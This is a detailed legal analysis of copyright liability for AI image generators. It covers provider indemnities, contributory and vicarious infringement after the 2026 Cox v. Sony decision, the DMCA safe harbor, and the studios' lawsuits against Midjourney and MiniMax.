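The standard terms for AI tools usually make the user responsible for infringement. OpenAI's Terms of Use, as the National Law Review quoted them in March 2026, prohibit using ChatGPT "in a way that infringes, misappropriates or violates anyone's rights". They also require business and organizational users to "indemnify and hold harmless" OpenAI against third-party claims over their use of ChatGPT or its outputs, including legal fees. A small company could therefore owe money to both the copyright owner and OpenAI over the same picture.

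Some business contracts instead make the AI company responsible for copyright claims against the customer. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend commercial customers against copyright claims over the output of its Copilot tools and to pay any resulting judgment or settlement. OpenAI made a similar promise that November to ChatGPT Enterprise customers and to developers who build on its models. Adobe offers to indemnify enterprise customers for certain images from its Firefly generator, which it markets as trained on licensed and public-domain material.

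The promise has important exclusions. Microsoft's commitment required customers to keep the built-in filters on and not to try to generate infringing material. OpenAI's service terms have excluded customers who knew or should have known that an output was likely to infringe, who disabled or ignored filters, who modified the output, or who had no right to use what they uploaded. They have also excluded trademark claims over output used in commerce. Providers revise these terms often, so a customer should check the version in its own contract.

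Under such terms, a customer who asks for Darth Vader by name would not be indemnified. The "should have known" exclusion could also defeat many indemnity claims over famous characters that appear by accident. The indemnity is therefore most useful for characters the customer could not reasonably have recognized, and owners may be less likely to sue over those.

### A bakery's mascot

Suppose a baker asks an image generator for "a cute yellow helper in goggles for a bakery logo". The tool returns a small yellow creature in blue overalls that closely resembles one of Universal's Minions. The baker doesn't recognize it and puts it on 2,000 cake boxes and the bakery's website, and Universal sends a letter alleging infringement.

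The bakery is probably liable. Yellow skin and goggles are only unprotected ideas, but the picture also copies the Minions' proportions, face and costume. The bakery could deny causing the first copy, but not the copies on its boxes and website. Fair use is a poor defense because the logo is commercial and doesn't comment on the Minions.

If the court counts one infringed work, statutory damages run from $750 to $30,000. If Universal persuades the court that the mascot copies three separate films, the range becomes $2,250 to $90,000. A bakery that stops at once has a good argument for an award near the bottom of the range, though probably not for the $200 minimum, since Minions films carry copyright notices. If the bakery keeps using the mascot after the letter, the maximum rises to $150,000 per work. Universal could also ask the court to make the bakery pay Universal's legal fees, which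 might exceed the damages. Most such disputes would probably end earlier, with a new logo and perhaps a small payment.

With an ordinary account, the bakery would bear all of this itself. Under terms like OpenAI's, it might also have to reimburse the provider if Universal sued both. With a typical business indemnity, the provider would defend the copyright claim and pay the award, as long as the bakery had left the filters on and hadn't edited the picture. The provider could still refuse, arguing that a business selling children's birthday cakes should have recognized a Minion.

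Universal would probably add a trademark claim because the bakery is using the creature as a logo to identify its business, which a poster might not do. If the indemnity excludes trademark claims, the bakery would have to defend that part alone. The bakery would normally have to pay for new boxes too, because these indemnities cover other people's claims and not the customer's own costs.

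## When a provider answers for its users' infringement

Even if a court decides that the user made a picture of Darth Vader, it may hold the provider secondarily liable as a contributory or vicarious infringer. Several copyright owners have dropped their contributory claims against AI companies since the Supreme Court's March 2026 decision in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*.

Judges developed both kinds of liability because the Copyright Act does not spell out either. The Act gives owners the exclusive right "to do and to authorize" certain acts. Ochoa quotes a congressional report saying that Congress included the words "to authorize" to avoid any doubt about the liability of contributory infringers.

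### From *Ben-Hur* to *Grokster*

The Supreme Court first found contributory infringement in *Kalem v. Harper Brothers* (1911). The Kalem Company had a writer read Lew Wallace's novel *Ben-Hur* and describe parts of it, then filmed actors performing those parts. It sold the 15-minute film to distributors, and theaters showed it. The Court assumed, without deciding, that Kalem could lawfully make the film, but held that showing it in a theater dramatized the novel, which only the copyright owner had the right to do.

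Kalem argued that it had merely sold the film, which buyers could also use innocently, for example at private showings. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes accepted that a liquor seller isn't responsible just because he supposes a buyer will break the law. But Kalem had advertised its film for dramatic showings and made it especially for that purpose.

Like Kalem, an AI provider supplies the infringing work through its system, but the comparison is limited. Kalem made one film for one obvious use, whereas an image generator draws Vader only when a user asks and also draws many other things.

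In *Gershwin Publishing v. Columbia Artists Management* (1971), the Second Circuit held a concert management company liable for unlicensed performances by its artists. It defined a contributory infringer as someone who, "with knowledge of the infringing activity, induces, causes or materially contributes to" it. Courts used this test for more than 50 years. By 2007 the Ninth Circuit had adapted it for online services. A company was liable if it knew that specific infringing material was available on its system, could take "simple measures" to prevent further damage, and continued to provide access.

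That version would have suited the film studios, because a studio could have sent a provider examples of Vader pictures, given it time to add his name to a filter, and sued if it did not.

File sharing produced the other main line of cases. Napster's users downloaded songs from each other's computers but found them through an index on Napster's servers. After the Ninth Circuit ruled against Napster in 2001, Grokster and StreamCast offered software that worked without a central index, so they couldn't control what people did with it. The Ninth Circuit held that the Betamax ruling protected both companies because the software had substantial lawful uses.

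The Supreme Court disagreed in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005). It held that the Betamax rule stops courts from inferring a bad intent merely because a company sold a product that some buyers use to infringe. It doesn't require them to ignore other evidence of intent. A company that distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the infringement that results. The Court relied on three kinds of evidence:

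- both companies had gone after former Napster users, who were a known source of demand for infringing copies;
- neither had tried to develop a filter;
- both sold advertising, so they earned more as people used the software more.

The Court added that the missing filter would not have been enough by itself to establish liability. Under *Grokster*, an image provider that advertised its tool with pictures of Elsa and told subscribers how to get her would therefore face a serious risk of liability, while one that advertised landscapes and had no filter probably would not.

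### What the Supreme Court decided in *Cox*

Cox sells internet access. In 2013 and 2014, Sony Music and other record companies sent Cox more than 163,000 notices that its subscribers were sharing music illegally. Cox had a 13-step policy that began with polite requests and could end with the account being closed. Over those two years, Cox closed 32 accounts for repeated infringement and hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills.

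A jury found Cox liable for contributory and vicarious infringement of 10,017 works. It awarded just under $100,000 per work, or about $1 billion in total. The Fourth Circuit rejected the vicarious claim and ordered a new trial on damages, but it upheld the finding of contributory infringement because Cox had kept serving subscribers it knew were infringing.

On March 25, 2026, all nine justices voted to reverse, according to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven of them. He held that a service provider is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use its service to infringe, and that an owner can prove this intent in only two ways:

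1. **Inducement.** The provider "actively encourages infringement through specific acts", as Grokster did with its marketing.
2. **A service tailored to infringement.** The service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

Cox had done neither. It had discouraged infringement, though weakly, and people use the internet for many lawful purposes. It was not liable merely for knowing that some subscribers would infringe and doing too little to stop them.

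Ochoa thinks the majority took too narrow a view. Thomas based his limit on a concurring opinion in *Grokster* that only three justices had signed, and that opinion did not say these were the only two routes to liability. Thomas also didn't discuss the decades of lower court decisions that had followed *Gershwin*. Ochoa's best criticism is that Thomas treated a service like a product. Unlike the maker of a video recorder, Cox dealt with its customers every month and could learn what particular accounts were doing. *Getting Online Copyright Right*, by the law professors Cotropia and Gibson (2026), calls the decision "a welcome corrective". Even Ochoa grants that the rule should be fairly easy to apply.

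Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but would not have limited liability to two routes. She would have kept the ordinary law of aiding and abetting, which covers a person who intentionally helps someone else do wrong. A court can sometimes infer that intent from what the defendant knew, if the harm was "substantially certain" to follow. Cox didn't know enough for that inference, because even after three notices about one family's connection, it could not tell whether the music had been shared by a particular member of the household or by a neighbor with the Wi-Fi password. Some of its connections served whole hospitals and military bases.

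The two opinions would lead to different results for an AI provider. A provider usually knows which account sent a prompt, what the prompt asked for and what the system returned. If one account requests Darth Vader every day and the provider learns that its owner sells the pictures on shirts, the provider can be nearly certain that the owner will sell more of them. That knowledge might be enough for liability under Sotomayor's opinion. Under Thomas's rule it isn't enough unless the provider also encouraged the user or offers a service with no substantial lawful use.

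*Cox* may matter less where the character is also a trademark. In *Inwood* (1982), the Supreme Court said a company contributes to trademark infringement if it keeps supplying someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing. Ochoa points out that this is almost the same standard the Court has now rejected for copyright, and he expects defendants to challenge it. For now, though, Disney might have an easier contributory claim over Vader's name on a shirt than over the picture of him. A trademark claim wouldn't help against private users, since such claims generally require use in commerce.

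### How *Cox* has affected suits against AI companies

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for direct infringement. It also claimed, as a backup, that if users were the direct infringers, the companies had knowingly contributed to their infringement. Judge Sidney Stein found the backup claim plausible under the law at the time. After *Cox*, OpenAI asked him to reject it, and the newspaper dropped it in June 2026 in *The Times's Response to OpenAI's Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings* (2026).

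Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026) notes that plaintiffs suing AI companies had typically relied on knowledge and material contribution, the theory that *Cox* rejected. It predicts that more of them will drop their contributory claims. If Stein decided that users make ChatGPT's outputs, the *Times* would no longer have a contributory claim to rely on.

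The *Times* also wanted to add two theories against Microsoft, that it had induced OpenAI to infringe during training and that it had supplied OpenAI with tools tailored to infringement. Stein refused on August 6, 2026. In a later brief, Microsoft (2026) quotes his reasoning that *Cox* hadn't changed either theory, so the newspapers could have raised both from the start. Allowing them now would have meant reopening the search for evidence about Microsoft's intent.

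According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim*, Stein also dismissed with prejudice the newspapers' claims about users, so they can't bring them again. The publisher Ziff Davis can still bring contributory claims over several newer models, including GPT-5, because that part of its case was on hold. Stein based his refusal to let the *Times* amend on timing, and he did not decide whether an AI company could ever induce infringement.

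A group of authors in the same litigation kept their contributory claim against Microsoft. They say Microsoft built OpenAI a "bespoke" and "tailored" supercomputer. In September, Microsoft asked Stein to reject the claim, arguing that it had tailored the machine to training models, not to infringing copyright. It pointed out that the authors say in their complaint that OpenAI could have trained on licensed or public-domain books, which would have used the same computer. This looks like a strong argument under *Cox*, since nearly every product is tailored to some use.

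#### A claim that survived

*Nazemian v. NVIDIA* shows how a plaintiff can still allege that a service is tailored to infringement. NVIDIA offers a toolkit for building language models. The authors suing it allege that the toolkit included scripts that automatically downloaded a dataset called The Pile and prepared it for training. They also allege that The Pile contained pirated copies of their books.

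NVIDIA argued that its toolkit had many lawful uses, as Cox's internet service did. On May 5, 2026, a federal court in California let the contributory claim proceed. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains that the authors had targeted the scripts, not the whole toolkit, and the court found it plausible that the scripts had no lawful use. NVIDIA may still disprove that, because The Pile contains many kinds of text besides books.

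Whether a service is tailored to infringement can depend on how much of it the court considers. A general image generator has plenty of lawful uses. A button inside it labeled "Put me in *Frozen*" has far fewer, as does a version of the model fine-tuned to draw only Elsa. The provider would argue that even that model could produce parodies, which are lawful. A court would then have to decide whether such uses are substantial in practice.

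Judging features separately lets a plaintiff make almost any tool look infringing by singling out a small enough part of it. The record button on a Betamax, for example, was mostly useful for copying television programs. A sensible limit would be to consider a feature separately only if the company built or promoted it separately, as NVIDIA allegedly did with its scripts. A generator's ability to draw Vader wouldn't meet that test, because it comes from the same parameters the generator uses to draw other characters.

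#### A narrower reading of *Cox*

Studios will probably cite *Michael Grecco Productions v. Twitter*, although it isn't about AI. Grecco, a photographer, had sent Twitter more than 100 notices about his pictures and alleges that it did nothing. Six days after *Cox*, a federal court in Los Angeles let all his copyright theories proceed. It distinguished *Cox* in a footnote, reasoning that Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement, while Twitter had allegedly ignored notices about specific works.

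If other judges follow *Grecco*, a provider that throws away a studio's letters would face a greater risk of liability than one that replies and adds a few names to a filter. Frankfurt Kurnit concludes that *Cox* does not protect willful blindness to specific infringement. That is hard to reconcile with Thomas's opinion, which mentioned Cox's warnings to show that the company hadn't induced anybody to infringe and didn't create a separate basis for liability for companies that do nothing. Ochoa reads the decision literally to mean that even knowledge of specific infringing files is not inducement without some active step to promote infringement. *Grecco* is also an early trial court ruling that binds no other judge.

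### Proving that a user infringed

A secondary claim fails unless the owner proves that somebody else, usually the user, infringed directly. That can be hard, because the provider has the records of what users did. Before suing, owners usually enter their own prompts and save the results. Courts have not settled how much those results prove.

Music publishers led by Concord sued Anthropic over song lyrics produced by its model, Claude. In March 2025 Judge Eumi Lee, in California, dismissed their secondary infringement claims but let them try again. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) reports that the publishers had alleged only that unidentified users "might" ask for lyrics. At the hearing, the publishers appeared to concede that at least some of their examples came from them or their investigators.

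According to Complete Music Update (2025), Anthropic argued that prompts from the publishers' investigators couldn't be infringement, because the publishers owned the lyrics. Lee did not decide the question, because the complaint mentioned only "users" in general.

The publishers rewrote their complaint, and in October 2025 Lee let the claims continue. In *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), she relied on new allegations about Anthropic's filters. The publishers alleged that Anthropic had collected real users' prompts and infringing outputs to improve the filters, received a notice whenever a request for lyrics triggered one, and studied cases in which they failed. Anthropic denied this, but a judge has to accept a plaintiff's factual allegations at that stage.

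On this reasoning, a filter could help prove that the provider knew about infringement. That would have been awkward, since a provider that checked nothing would have known less. *Cox* has removed most of this problem for contributory claims, because knowledge alone is no longer enough for liability.

A New York court was less demanding in *Advance Local Media v. Cohere*. News publishers sued Cohere, an AI company, over answers that allegedly copied or closely summarized their articles. Cohere objected that the publishers had prompted its system themselves and had not shown that any real customer infringed. In November 2025, Judge Colleen McMahon allowed the publishers' secondary claims to proceed, which meant accepting that users had at least plausibly infringed.

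The two cases conflict less than they appear to. Lee dismissed a vague complaint and left the status of test prompts open, while McMahon decided only whether the publishers could go on to gather evidence. A test prompt, like the look-alikes Marvel made in *City of Heroes*, shows what the system can produce but not that any real user infringed.

An owner's own prompts are stronger evidence against a provider if real users are likely to type the same words. A long prompt engineered to extract the fourth paragraph of an old news article proves little about what ordinary customers do. But people obviously ask for things like "Darth Vader with a red lightsaber", and some of them post the results. The studios should therefore find it easier than the news publishers to show that users ask for infringing material, at least when the prompt names the character.

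#### What happened to the claims against Anthropic

On April 20, 2026, less than four weeks after *Cox*, the publishers dropped both secondary claims with prejudice, before their evidence on those claims was tested (Concord Music Group, *Publishers' Notice of Voluntary Dismissal of Counts II and III with Prejudice*, 2026). Anthropic was preparing to ask for judgment before trial. The publishers didn't explain why they dropped the claims, even though *Cox* had not addressed the vicarious one. Their direct claim continued. According to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*, the judge called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" at a hearing in October 2026 and said she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output at issue.

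In a second suit, over more than 20,000 songs, the publishers moved their contributory claim from Anthropic to two of its founders, Dario Amodei and Benjamin Mann. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *After Supreme Court's decision in Cox Communications, Concord Music changes its claim* (2026) suggests that they did so to focus on the two men's intent. The publishers allege that Amodei directed employees to download pirated books, so this claim does not involve Claude's users. They later dropped a vicarious claim from this suit as well, this time without prejudice, according to AI Musicpreneur.

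Outputs were also disputed in the music publishers' case against Anthropic. PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting* (2026) reports that Anthropic objected because the complaint had no example of Claude reproducing any of the 20,517 works. In November 2026 a judge dismissed claims against Anthropic and Amodei but allowed the publishers to amend them, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. Amodei's motion hadn't challenged the contributory infringement claim.

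### Control and profit

Vicarious liability grew out of the rule that employers answer for their employees. Courts later extended it to other relationships. In a 1963 case, the Second Circuit held a chain of stores liable for bootleg records sold by an independent business that ran the stores' record departments. The chain was liable because it had the power to supervise that business and took a share of its sales, even though it did not know the records were illegal.

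To establish vicarious liability, a copyright owner must prove that the defendant had the right and ability to supervise the infringing conduct and a direct financial interest in it. The owner need not prove knowledge or intent, which makes the claim attractive after *Cox*, and Ochoa predicts that owners will turn to it. He also thinks that an honest reading of *Cox* should make vicarious liability as hard to impose on internet access providers as contributory liability. The Supreme Court did not address that question in *Cox* because it had refused in June 2025 to hear Sony's appeal on vicarious liability.

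#### Whether a filter shows control

Most AI providers would struggle to deny that they can control their users. Ochoa says that most courts find control if the defendant can cut off a user's access. Napster had enough control because it could search its index for infringing songs and block the people who shared them. A company that runs an image generator can refuse a prompt, check the picture before delivering it and close the user's account. Someone who publishes a model for people to run on their own computers can do none of this and would have a good defense.

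A working filter shows that the provider can stop at least some infringement. But the Supreme Court has described a vicarious infringer as someone who profits from direct infringement "while declining to exercise a right to stop or limit it". A provider that blocks Darth Vader is exercising that right, so the filter should help the provider more than it hurts, as long as it works.

No filter works perfectly, though, and it isn't clear how good one has to be. In *Napster*, the Ninth Circuit wrote that a company must use its right to police to the fullest extent. Taken literally, that could make a provider liable if it blocks names but lets descriptions through, as several did in the tests by Sony's researchers. It would also push providers to block parodies and public-domain characters, since they lose little by wrongly refusing a prompt. It would be fairer to hold a provider liable only if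 it failed to take the measures that were practical for it. This would add fault to a rule that has traditionally not required it, but courts will probably want some way to distinguish a careful provider from one that never tried.

#### Whether a subscription is a direct financial benefit

A direct financial benefit from infringement is harder for owners to prove. Cox charged a flat monthly fee, and the Fourth Circuit held that this was not such a benefit, because Cox would have earned the same amount if every subscriber had stopped infringing. Some subscribers who infringed paid more for faster service, but people also want faster service for lawful films and games. Sony had no evidence that the chance to infringe attracted anybody to Cox.

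A flat subscription to an image generator looks similar. A subscriber who generates 100 landscapes pays the same as one who generates 100 images of Darth Vader, and both can benefit from a more expensive plan with faster generation. A provider that charges for each picture is in a weaker position. In *Concord*, Judge Lee accepted that Anthropic might benefit directly because it allegedly earned money each time a user asked for lyrics and again each time Claude supplied them. Anthropic would presumably have earned just as much from a request for a recipe, so payment per request still shows only that infringement adds to revenue like any other use.

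The more important question is probably whether protected characters attract customers. Lee also relied on the publishers' claim that Claude would be less popular without their lyrics. The benefit has to come from the works of the owner who sues, so Disney has to show that people enjoy drawing its characters in particular, not just famous characters in general.

Disney could probably produce some evidence of that. OpenAI agreed to license Disney's characters for Sora, which suggests that it expected users to want them. A sharp fall in subscriptions after a provider blocked a studio's characters would be stronger evidence. Users complained when OpenAI tightened Sora's filters, but their complaints prove little if they kept paying. By contrast, the provider of a design app that includes an image generator among 50 other features could plausibly argue that hardly anybody subscribes to make pictures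 of Elsa.

Vicarious liability is therefore the best secondary claim left against a typical provider of a general image generator. A copyright owner should be able to prove control, and may be able to prove financial benefit if its characters are famous and the provider's records show that they attract users.

### Whether the safe harbor covers generated pictures

Even if an owner can prove all this, an online service may have a defense in Section 512 of the Copyright Act. Congress enacted it in 1998, when internet companies feared being held liable for their users' infringement. The section limits liability for four activities: passing data through a network, temporarily storing copies to speed up access, hosting material for users, and linking to it. A generator's operator would normally rely on the protection for hosting.

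A hosting service must meet several conditions. Ochoa summarizes them:

- It must have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances, and must reasonably carry it out.
- It must not know of specific infringing material, or must remove it quickly once it does.
- It must remove material quickly after a proper notice from the owner.
- It must not receive a financial benefit directly from infringing activity that it has the right and ability to control.

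A provider doesn't have to monitor its users or look for infringement. Cox lost the protection in an earlier case because it had not really enforced its repeat-infringer policy.

The section's hosting protection covers only infringement "by reason of the storage at the direction of a user". A provider that only stores a film still of Vader uploaded by a user fits this description. It probably also fits if a user posts a generated picture to a public gallery that the provider hosts, at least if the complaint is about the hosting. But an owner who objects to the *making* of the picture isn't complaining about storage. No American court appears to have decided whether the safe harbor covers an image that the provider's own model generated.

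An AI company has a respectable argument that the hosting protection should cover the pictures its model generates. Courts have extended that protection to some automatic processing, such as converting an uploaded video into a format that other people can play. The company could say that generating a picture is also an automatic step that a user starts. However, a converted video is still the video the user uploaded, whereas the model creates a new picture, often from only a sentence. The Zazzle ruling drew a similar line between displaying users' pictures and making products from them.

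The uploaded character in a new pose falls between these examples. The safe harbor could cover the upload, but probably not the new picture, because the provider's model generated it. The provider also can't easily claim the protection for merely passing data through a network, which requires the service to leave the content unmodified.

A provider that got past this problem could still fail the condition about profit and control. To find control, courts require "something more" than the ability to remove material, because otherwise every service that obeyed takedown notices would lose its protection. Running the model that generates the picture seems to meet that standard. The condition would then depend on whether the provider profits directly, which is also the hardest part of a vicarious claim.

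Takedown notices also work poorly for generators. A notice identifies a particular item, such as a video at a given URL, and removing it usually solves the problem for a while. But if a provider deletes one picture of Elsa, the next user can make another within seconds. To stop that, the provider would have to filter new requests, which the safe harbor doesn't generally require.

Sotomayor warned that the *Cox* ruling "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence", because internet companies no longer need it to defeat most contributory claims. Thomas answered that the provision only creates extra defenses. Google seems to have reached the same conclusion as Sotomayor. Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Cox' Pivot Moots Publishers' Discovery Ask, Court Says* (2026) reports that Google dropped its safe harbor defense in a suit over advertisements for counterfeit textbooks. The judge then decided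 that the publishers no longer needed to see the notices Google had received from other copyright owners, since failing to qualify for the safe harbor doesn't weaken a company's other defenses.

Ochoa still advises hosting services to follow the takedown rules, because the safe harbor also protects them against direct and vicarious claims, which don't depend on intent. AI companies now have most reason to fear these claims. A provider with a public gallery should therefore answer takedown notices and close the accounts of repeat infringers, even though this is unlikely to protect it when the copyright owner sues over the generation itself.

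## The film studios' suits against Midjourney and MiniMax

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in federal court in Los Angeles on June 11, 2025. Warner Bros. filed a similar suit on September 4, and that month all three studios sued MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo AI. Bloomberg's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) pointed out that these suits concentrate on outputs. The judges may therefore have to decide, in a single case, whether a character is protected, who made the picture, whether the use was fair and whether a company is liable for its users. As of early December 2026, none of these suits appears to have produced a decision based on evidence.

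### The complaint against Midjourney

Disney and Universal's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) covers characters from *Star Wars*, Marvel, *The Simpsons*, Pixar, Disney's classic animation, *Despicable Me* and DreamWorks. The studios introduce nearly every group as having "expressive conceptual and physical qualities that make them distinctive and immediately recognizable", evidently with the Ninth Circuit's character test in mind. They describe some characters in detail, such as Shrek, a bald, dull-green ogre with trumpet-shaped ears. For others, such as Chewbacca, they give little more than a name and a picture.

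The complaint sets 31 prompts and their outputs beside the studios' own pictures. All but two of the prompts name a character, film or series. The exceptions are "Superhero fight scene", which produced Spider-Man, and "Pixar", which produced Sulley from *Monsters, Inc.* The studios also reprint results from Marcus and Southen's tests, including these:

| Prompt, without its technical settings | Characters in the output, according to the studios |
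| --- | --- |
| "yellow 3d cartoon character with goggles and overalls" | Minions |
| "popular 90's animated cartoon with yellow skin" | The Simpsons |
| "black armor with light sword, movie screencap" | Darth Vader and the Mandalorian |
| "man in robes with light sword, movie screen cap" | Luke Skywalker |
| "animated toys" | *Toy Story* characters |

The prompt for "animated toys" helps the studios more on volitional conduct than the prompt for a yellow cartoon character with goggles and overalls, because it is better evidence that Midjourney, and not the user, made the copy. Anyone who asks for the yellow character probably has a Minion in mind, but "animated toys" could describe almost any toy character.

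Eleven of the 31 prompts are requests for a screenshot or a movie still, as in "Chewbacca, screenshot from movie". Midjourney can argue that users who typed those words were asking for a copy. That would support the claim that the user caused the copying, but it wouldn't make the picture lawful.

The studios call Midjourney "a virtual vending machine". The comparison fits their allegation that Midjourney selected their works for training, since a vending machine's owner decides what goes into it. But they also quote Midjourney's founder, David Holz, as saying that the company "grabs everything they can" and dumps it in a huge file. That remark supports their claim that Midjourney copied without permission but weakens their claim that it selected particular works.

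The studios mainly claim that Midjourney infringes directly, both when it trains its models and when it produces pictures. They also claim that it is secondarily liable, in case the court decides that subscribers make the pictures. To support the second claim, they searched Midjourney's public Explore page for 32 names and titles, from "Iron Man" to "Kung Fu Panda", and included screenshots of the results. The page also displays the prompts behind the pictures, and the studios say this encourages subscribers to ask for the same thing.

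The studios also cite Reddit posts, including a Midjourney picture of Darth Vader that received 116 votes. Unlike the studios' own prompts, the Explore page and the Reddit posts show what other people made. They are weaker evidence that these characters attract subscribers, because a handful of posts can't show why nearly 21 million people signed up.

#### The filter that Midjourney allegedly removed

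Midjourney already blocks some requests for nudity and violence. The studios argue that it could block their characters the same way, by rejecting prompts and checking finished pictures, as other AI services do. They say they both wrote to Midjourney before suing and that Midjourney changed nothing.

In the *Joint Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a planning document that Disney, Universal and Midjourney filed that October, the studios added that Midjourney had briefly used such a filter. After they sued, Midjourney launched a feature that turns pictures into videos. According to the studios, the feature at first refused to animate some pictures of their characters, but Midjourney lifted the restriction about two months later.

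If this is right, Midjourney will have trouble arguing that filtering is impractical. But the filter applied only to videos and only to some of the pictures, so the episode doesn't show that Midjourney could reliably catch a character the user never named.

#### What the studios want

The studios ask for damages plus Midjourney's profits or, if they prefer, statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work. They also want an injunction that would stop Midjourney from offering its image or video service without "appropriate copyright protection measures". They don't define those measures or expressly ask the court to order any model destroyed.

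The injunction may matter more than the statutory damages. Even for 200 works at the maximum rate, damages would be $30 million, and Midjourney admits that it took in more than $200 million in 2023. An order to filter would change the product for as long as the order lasted, and a judge would have to decide how many filtering failures to tolerate.

### Midjourney's defense

In its answer of August 2025, Midjourney (2025) denied infringing any of the studios' works. It described training as learning patterns from billions of captioned pictures, much as people learn to draw, and called this fair use. It cited the *Bartz* and *Kadrey* rulings, which came out about two weeks after Disney and Universal sued. Those rulings support its defense of training much more than its defense of outputs.

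Midjourney called its platform "an instrument for user expression" that makes pictures only at users' direction, often after long trial and error. It also argued that it can't know whether a picture infringes without a notice from the owner and knowledge of how the picture is used, because a famous character might appear in fan art, social criticism or an early design sketch. In the joint report, it added that users had made more than a billion pictures, the vast majority of them unrelated to the studios' works.

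Midjourney's argument about use has some force, since the same picture of Vader can be lawful in a satire and infringing on a shirt. But direct infringement doesn't require knowledge, so Midjourney's uncertainty about a user's plans would matter only if a court decided that users make the pictures. It is also hard to see a critical purpose in a prompt like "Yoda with lightsaber, IMAX".

Midjourney said the studios should have sent takedown notices listing the web address of each infringing picture. This argument is reasonable for the Explore page, but it responds poorly to the studios' complaint about new pictures.

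Two of Midjourney's admissions may hurt it. The first is that it has adopted no measures specific to the studios' works, though it denies that it has to. The second is that it has "the right and ability to moderate user prompts", which comes close to conceding control, one of the two elements of a vicarious liability claim. Midjourney denies the other element, that it profits directly because people subscribe to make pictures of these characters.

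Midjourney also accuses the studios of "unclean hands", a defense that can bar a plaintiff whose own conduct was unfair. It says that dozens of its subscribers have studio email addresses and that the studios' visual effects contractors use Midjourney. The defense seems unlikely to defeat the whole suit, because a studio can use an AI tool without consenting to every picture the tool makes. It could matter for particular pictures if studio employees or contractors made them.

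### The ruling against MiniMax

Hailuo AI makes pictures and short videos from text prompts. According to Disney's *Complaint* (2025), a simple request for Darth Vader produces high-quality, downloadable images and videos of him. The studios sued Nanonoble, a Singapore company, and its Shanghai affiliate, which does business as MiniMax.

On May 22, 2026, Judge Stanley Blumenfeld denied both companies' request to dismiss the suit. MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the studios had plausibly alleged "widespread, intentional acts of direct and secondary infringement". He also rejected the argument that an American court lacked jurisdiction over the defendants. Loeb & Loeb report that MiniMax's application to register its name as a US trademark was enough of a connection to the United States at this stage.

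#### The objection about registration

According to AI Law Wiki's *News Disney v MiniMax Motions Dismiss 2026*, Nanonoble argued that the studios had not shown that they registered individual characters, as opposed to the films containing them. This objection could have ended the case because copyright owners generally have to register before they sue.

Blumenfeld relied on *Towle*, the Batmobile ruling, which holds that copyright extends to sufficiently distinctive elements of a work, including characters. He found that the complaint identified dozens of well-known characters that met this standard. On this reasoning, Disney can sue over Elsa using its registration for *Frozen*, which seems right because Elsa is part of what Disney registered.

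Midjourney has raised a narrower version of the objection that Blumenfeld's ruling may not answer. It says many of the registrations in the complaint expressly exclude material relating to the characters. For example, a sequel's registration might exclude anything already in the first film. The studios can often point to the earlier registration instead, and their complaint lists *Iron Man*, *Iron Man 2* and *Iron Man 3* separately. This will be harder for characters that first appeared decades ago, because Midjourney also questions whether the owners of older works followed the notice and renewal rules of the time.

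#### The direct and contributory claims

On the direct infringement claim, Blumenfeld held that samples the studios' lawyers had generated plausibly showed that Hailuo AI "readily produces infringing images when prompted". His order reproduced an example with R2-D2 and C-3PO (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Blumenfeld Jr. rejects motions to dismiss*). Similarity posed little difficulty because the studios had alleged what Bloomberg's *Disney's Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026) describes as "near-perfect likenesses".

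The contributory claim survived because of MiniMax's advertising. The studios allege that MiniMax promoted Hailuo AI as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket" and used AI-generated images and videos of their superheroes in advertisements on WeChat, TikTok and Instagram. They say it also paid Instagram users to promote the service with pictures of the studios' characters. Blumenfeld held that such targeted advertising, if it happened as alleged, was an affirmative step to induce infringement.

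Inducement is one of the two routes to contributory liability that *Cox* left open. Advertising with pictures of superheroes is a very clear example of it, because a company that does so can't easily claim that it never meant users to make such pictures.

The court assessed only the studios' allegations, so its order doesn't establish that MiniMax infringed. The studios still have to prove what the advertisements showed, who was responsible for them and what users did. MiniMax can argue that its users made the pictures or that the use was fair. The order doesn't bind Judge John Kronstadt, who is hearing the Midjourney case in the same court.

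### Midjourney's motion under *Cox*

In July 2026 Midjourney asked Kronstadt to rule that the contributory claim fails as a matter of law, a strategy OpenAI had already used successfully, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Citing Supreme Court's decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment*. Midjourney did this through a motion for judgment on the pleadings, which resembles a motion to dismiss but comes after the defendant has answered. It argued that it had neither displayed copyrighted material nor encouraged users to produce it, according to Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026).

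According to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*, the studios replied that Midjourney had misread *Cox* and that the decision still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement. MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026) reports that they also argued that their complaints contain plenty of allegations about Midjourney's intent and that the motion ignored their vicarious liability claim.

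Midjourney replied in late August that the studios were relying on unreasonable inferences and on the conduct of third parties. It argued that none of this amounted to the "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement the law requires, as MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026) reports. The motion was still pending in mid-October 2026.

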